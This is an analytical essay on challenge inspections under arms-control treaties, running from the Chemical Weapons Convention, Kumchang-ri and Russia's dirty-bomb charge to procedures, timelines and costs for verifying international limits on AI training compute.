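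Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides the strongest right of inspection. Any member can request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council votes to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The host can delay entry for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country, and they can then stay for 84 hours. Under "managed access", the host may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers to protect unrelated secrets, but it must try to answer the charge in some other way.

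No state had requested a challenge inspection by mid-2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and no request has come to light since. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which would carry one out, still reports on its preparations, as in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). OPCW (2025) reminded member states that its staff cannot start an investigation themselves.

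In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe that states do not request such inspections when the violator has a great-power patron. This can't be the whole explanation, because the patron would need 31 votes to block an inspection. A government may also fear the embarrassment of finding nothing, the exposure of its intelligence sources or a retaliatory request.

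Some governments have used force instead. *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (Stricker, 2026) reports that in June 2025 Israel bombed an Iranian research complex where, Israel said, Iran was turning anaesthetics and opioids into weapons. Israel could not request an inspection because it has not ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States, which had already declared Iran in breach, could have requested one. An inspection might not have settled the matter, but the bombing made it harder to establish what had been at the site.

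The suspicion that Syria had not declared all its chemical weapons was right. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but inspectors spent the next decade questioning gaps in its declaration. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argued that the American-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead of launching air strikes in April 2018. In May 2026, after the government had fallen, inspectors found undeclared chemical munitions, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). OPCW (2026) counted more than 100 places that may have been involved in the programme, so a single challenge inspection could easily have missed the weapons.

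### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building a nuclear reactor or a plutonium plant inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. Either would have broken the 1994 agreement that froze North Korea's plutonium programme. The suspicion became public in August. North Korea demanded $300 million for a visit, then agreed in March 1999 to let Americans in. The United States promised food aid at about the same time but denied that the aid was payment for the visit.

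The American team visited the site in May and found a large complex of empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that it held neither a reactor nor a plutonium plant, and that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a plutonium-producing reactor. A second visit a year later found no important change.

The Americans visited Kumchang-ri nine months after the suspicion became public, which gave North Korea enough time to remove equipment. But North Korea could not easily have changed the dimensions of the tunnels, so the visit was still informative. The Americans learned much less about the rest of the country, so they could not rule out violations elsewhere. In 2002 they accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant.

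### Russia's "dirty bomb" charge

On 23 October 2022, eight months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Russian defence minister told several NATO counterparts by telephone that Ukraine might be preparing a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. The United States, Britain and France called the claim transparently false and feared that Russia wanted a pretext for escalation. One photograph that Russia published as evidence showed smoke detectors in Slovenia.

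Ukraine invited the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect. Inspectors visited three places that Russia had named, and on 3 November, 11 days after the calls, the agency reported no sign of undeclared nuclear activities or materials. Russia's charge was specific enough for the inspectors to check, but the visits could not prove that nobody in Ukraine had a dirty bomb, since someone could make one with a radioactive source from a hospital.

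That autumn Russia also accused Ukraine and the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Russia asked the Security Council for an investigation, but only China voted with it, and nobody carried out a comparable check on the ground.

A government that accuses another because of a worst-case reading believes its own charge, so it may change its mind if inspectors find no violation. If it is accusing in bad faith, it does not care whether the charge is true, and the accusation is not evidence for or against a violation. Inspectors can still deny such a government a pretext by checking the charge quickly, provided that the government has to name a place and say what they should find there.

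The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the council review whether an inspection request was abusive and consider making the accuser pay. Such a penalty should apply to fabricated evidence, not to honest mistakes, because a government that requests inspections whenever it sees a 30 per cent chance of a violation will be wrong 70 per cent of the time, even if its estimates are perfect.

### Three inspections or seven?

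In the test-ban talks of 1960, the Soviet Union offered three inspections of suspicious tremors a year and the United States wanted about 20. In 1963 the Soviet Union again offered three, while the United States had lowered its request to seven, partly because seismology had improved.

Suppose there were 50 ambiguous tremors a year and inspectors chose which to visit at random.

| Secret tests among the 50 tremors | Chance of visiting at least one with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
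|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 5 | 28% | 55% |

Inspectors who chose the most suspicious tremors would do better, but neither quota would make detection close to certain. Either might still deter cheating. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* uses the rule that a state is deterred when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the gain from cheating. Assuming inspectors always recognised a test site when they visited it, seven visits would deter a single test if the loss from being caught were about seven times the gain from the test. With three visits, the loss would have to be about 17 times the gain.

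Seismologists could estimate the number of ambiguous tremors, but they could not say how much one secret test would matter, how much being caught cheating would hurt Moscow, or how much spying the Soviet Union should tolerate. Daley notes that the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so a compromise of five inspections might not have produced a ban.

### Inspections in the AI proposals

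*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with a quota of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. A suspected state would have to acknowledge a query within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If an Executive Council approved an inspection, the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. A technical body would gather the evidence and run the monitoring.

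The deadlines are short, but the council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could approve an inspection only if both agreed. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. A formal finding against either would also seem to need its consent. But the draft lets a party take "protective actions", including sabotage and military strikes, on credible evidence and as a last resort, with the council reviewing them afterwards. A great power could thus be attacked over a charge that inspectors had never checked. The chemical convention's voting rule, which excludes both accuser and accused, would require a larger council.

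The draft also contains a worst-case reading, because it presumes that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits aims at superintelligence. Training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations would need approval, and 16 H100s could perform that many in about nine days at the rate assumed earlier. A company that misunderstood the rules could therefore be presumed to be seeking superintelligence. The treaty could punish unapproved training without assuming anything about its purpose.

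A visit to one site may also prove little. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a state that spreads a forbidden training run over thousands of small sites. Each site's owner could deny doing anything wrong. Counting the chips at one site would show nothing illegal, so inspectors would have to find evidence linking it to the others, such as network records.

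Baker and colleagues list escalating responses to ambiguous evidence, from asking for clarification to pausing the suspect's computers, but they do not say who should judge a violation. They also suggest partial penalties, so that a state cannot hide a large violation among many small, doubtful ones. But partial penalties would fall on innocent states too. Checking a larger random sample of the suspect's work would also discourage hiding violations this way, and it would produce better evidence.

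Daley proposes a technical secretariat that both sides would govern. It would receive narrowly defined records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and request managed access if it found a discrepancy. Its monitoring should have what he calls filterability, which means that monitors can learn whether a state is complying without learning related secrets, and the state can check what they collected, kept and passed on.

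Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if monitors can choose the questions. If monitors could ask whether a run exceeded any size they liked, ten questions would be enough to determine the size of a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> operations to within about 1 per cent. The parties should therefore fix the question in advance, for example "Did this run exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations?", and limit how often monitors can ask it.

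The chemical convention's managed access would need changes to work at a data centre. Logging off the computers protects secrets at a chemical plant, but at a data centre it could hide the evidence inspectors came to see. Daley admits that filterability against a determined state is still a conjecture. Joint trials, like the 1988 experiment on measuring nuclear tests, could show how much secret information a method leaks before either side depends on it.

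### A ladder of responses

A compute cap could combine these procedures in steps, each requiring stronger evidence than the last. The five-day limit for a query comes from the MIRI draft, and the other time limits below are illustrative.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Any unexplained sign, such as an undeclared building with heavy cooling | Any party | 5 days |
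| Data request | No answer, or one that conflicts with known facts | Technical secretariat | 5 days |
| Visit | An unexplained sign much likelier at a hidden project than at an honest site | The accuser, unless a large majority of other members objects | 4 days |
| Pause of the disputed work | Signs of a large run that may end before a finding | Secretariat, for a fixed period | Until the finding |
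| Finding | Records or physical evidence that the innocent explanations cannot account for | A panel without the accuser or accused | 14 days |

The liquid-cooling deliveries to the undeclared ten-megawatt building would justify a query. If the owner then declared 4,000 H100s, the secretariat could ask for purchase records and power readings. If the building used enough electricity for 10,000 H100s and had no other equipment to explain it, inspectors would have grounds to visit. They could count the chips and check sealed logs, and might find evidence of a forbidden run or 6,000 chips serving ordinary customers that the owner had forgotten to declare.

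If a state refuses access, the inquiry should move to the next step, but the refusal should not count as proof of a hidden project. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could either presume that an uncooperative state is guilty or treat the refusal as a procedural violation. The second rule is better because it lets the other parties penalise a refusal without claiming to know what is inside the building. Many governments made that claim about Saddam's palaces.

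The panel must also be free to report that it could not establish a violation. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that every investigation end by attributing the anomaly to error or malice. That is sensible for technical faults, but a panel required to choose between the two would sometimes have to guess.

### A year, a month and a week

Suppose monitors notice a forbidden run seven days after it starts. The query, data request, visit and finding take another 28 days, so the finding comes on day 35. The table shows how much breakout time remains at that point, and how much would remain if the process stopped earlier.

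| Breakout time | Finding, with no pause (day 35) | Pause after the visit (day 21) | Pause one day after detection (day 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 330 days left | 344 days left | 357 days left |
| A month | 5 days too late | 9 days left | 22 days left |
| A week | 28 days too late | 14 days too late | 1 day too late |

If the parties have a year, they can take every step in order and even repeat a visit. If they have a month, they need a pause before the finding. If they have only a week, monitors must also detect the run sooner, which probably requires equipment already installed at the site. Under the strictest proposed cap, 10,000 H100s could finish a forbidden run in a day and a half, so a procedure that begins with a query would be too slow.

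An early pause will often stop innocent work, so it should be cheap and carry no implication of guilt. Pausing 10,000 H100s for four weeks would cost about $13 million at the $2 an hour per chip that Baker and colleagues assume. The parties could compensate the owner if the panel found no violation. Pausing a million chips would cost about $1.3 billion, and switching off a bank's or hospital's servers could do serious harm, so a pause should cover only the disputed work. The ladder puts the pause after the visit, but the pause has to come first when the breakout time is short. Under the action threshold, a pause can be justified on weaker evidence than a strike.

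### Does delay help cheaters?

A state could delete logs or copy a trained model onto a portable drive during the 24 hours before inspectors enter. Removing 10,000 H100s would be harder, since they would typically fill 1,250 servers and officials would be watching the gates. Sealed logs stored outside the operator's control would also survive. Inspectors therefore have a reasonable chance of proving that a run took place, but much less chance of recovering every copy of the model. The risk of missing copies is a reason to pause the work early, but not to bomb the building, since bombing would not recover them either.

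### Would inspectors spy?

Some inspectors probably would spy, as the CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq showed. Monitoring that can be filtered, a record of everything the inspectors take away and a limit on visits would reduce the danger, but states would still have to trade some security for transparency. A state that fears spying should have to offer another way of answering the question, such as rerunning part of a declared job on a computer that both sides have checked. If it rejected every alternative, outsiders would have better grounds for suspicion.

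### Can a great power ignore the result?

No panel could force the United States or China to close a data centre, and Russia's treatment of New START shows how easily a powerful state can stop cooperating. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would help when allies are afraid to speak, but a trigger with many false alarms would quickly use up the 20 visits, so it should prompt a query first.

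A finding can still influence governments that have not taken sides, and it can show an accuser that its suspicion was wrong. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW to send the inspectors' final report to every member, whatever the council later decides. An AI agreement could copy this rule. A guilty great power could reject the report but could not keep other members from reading it. The rule would also prevent an accuser from suppressing a report that cleared the accused state.
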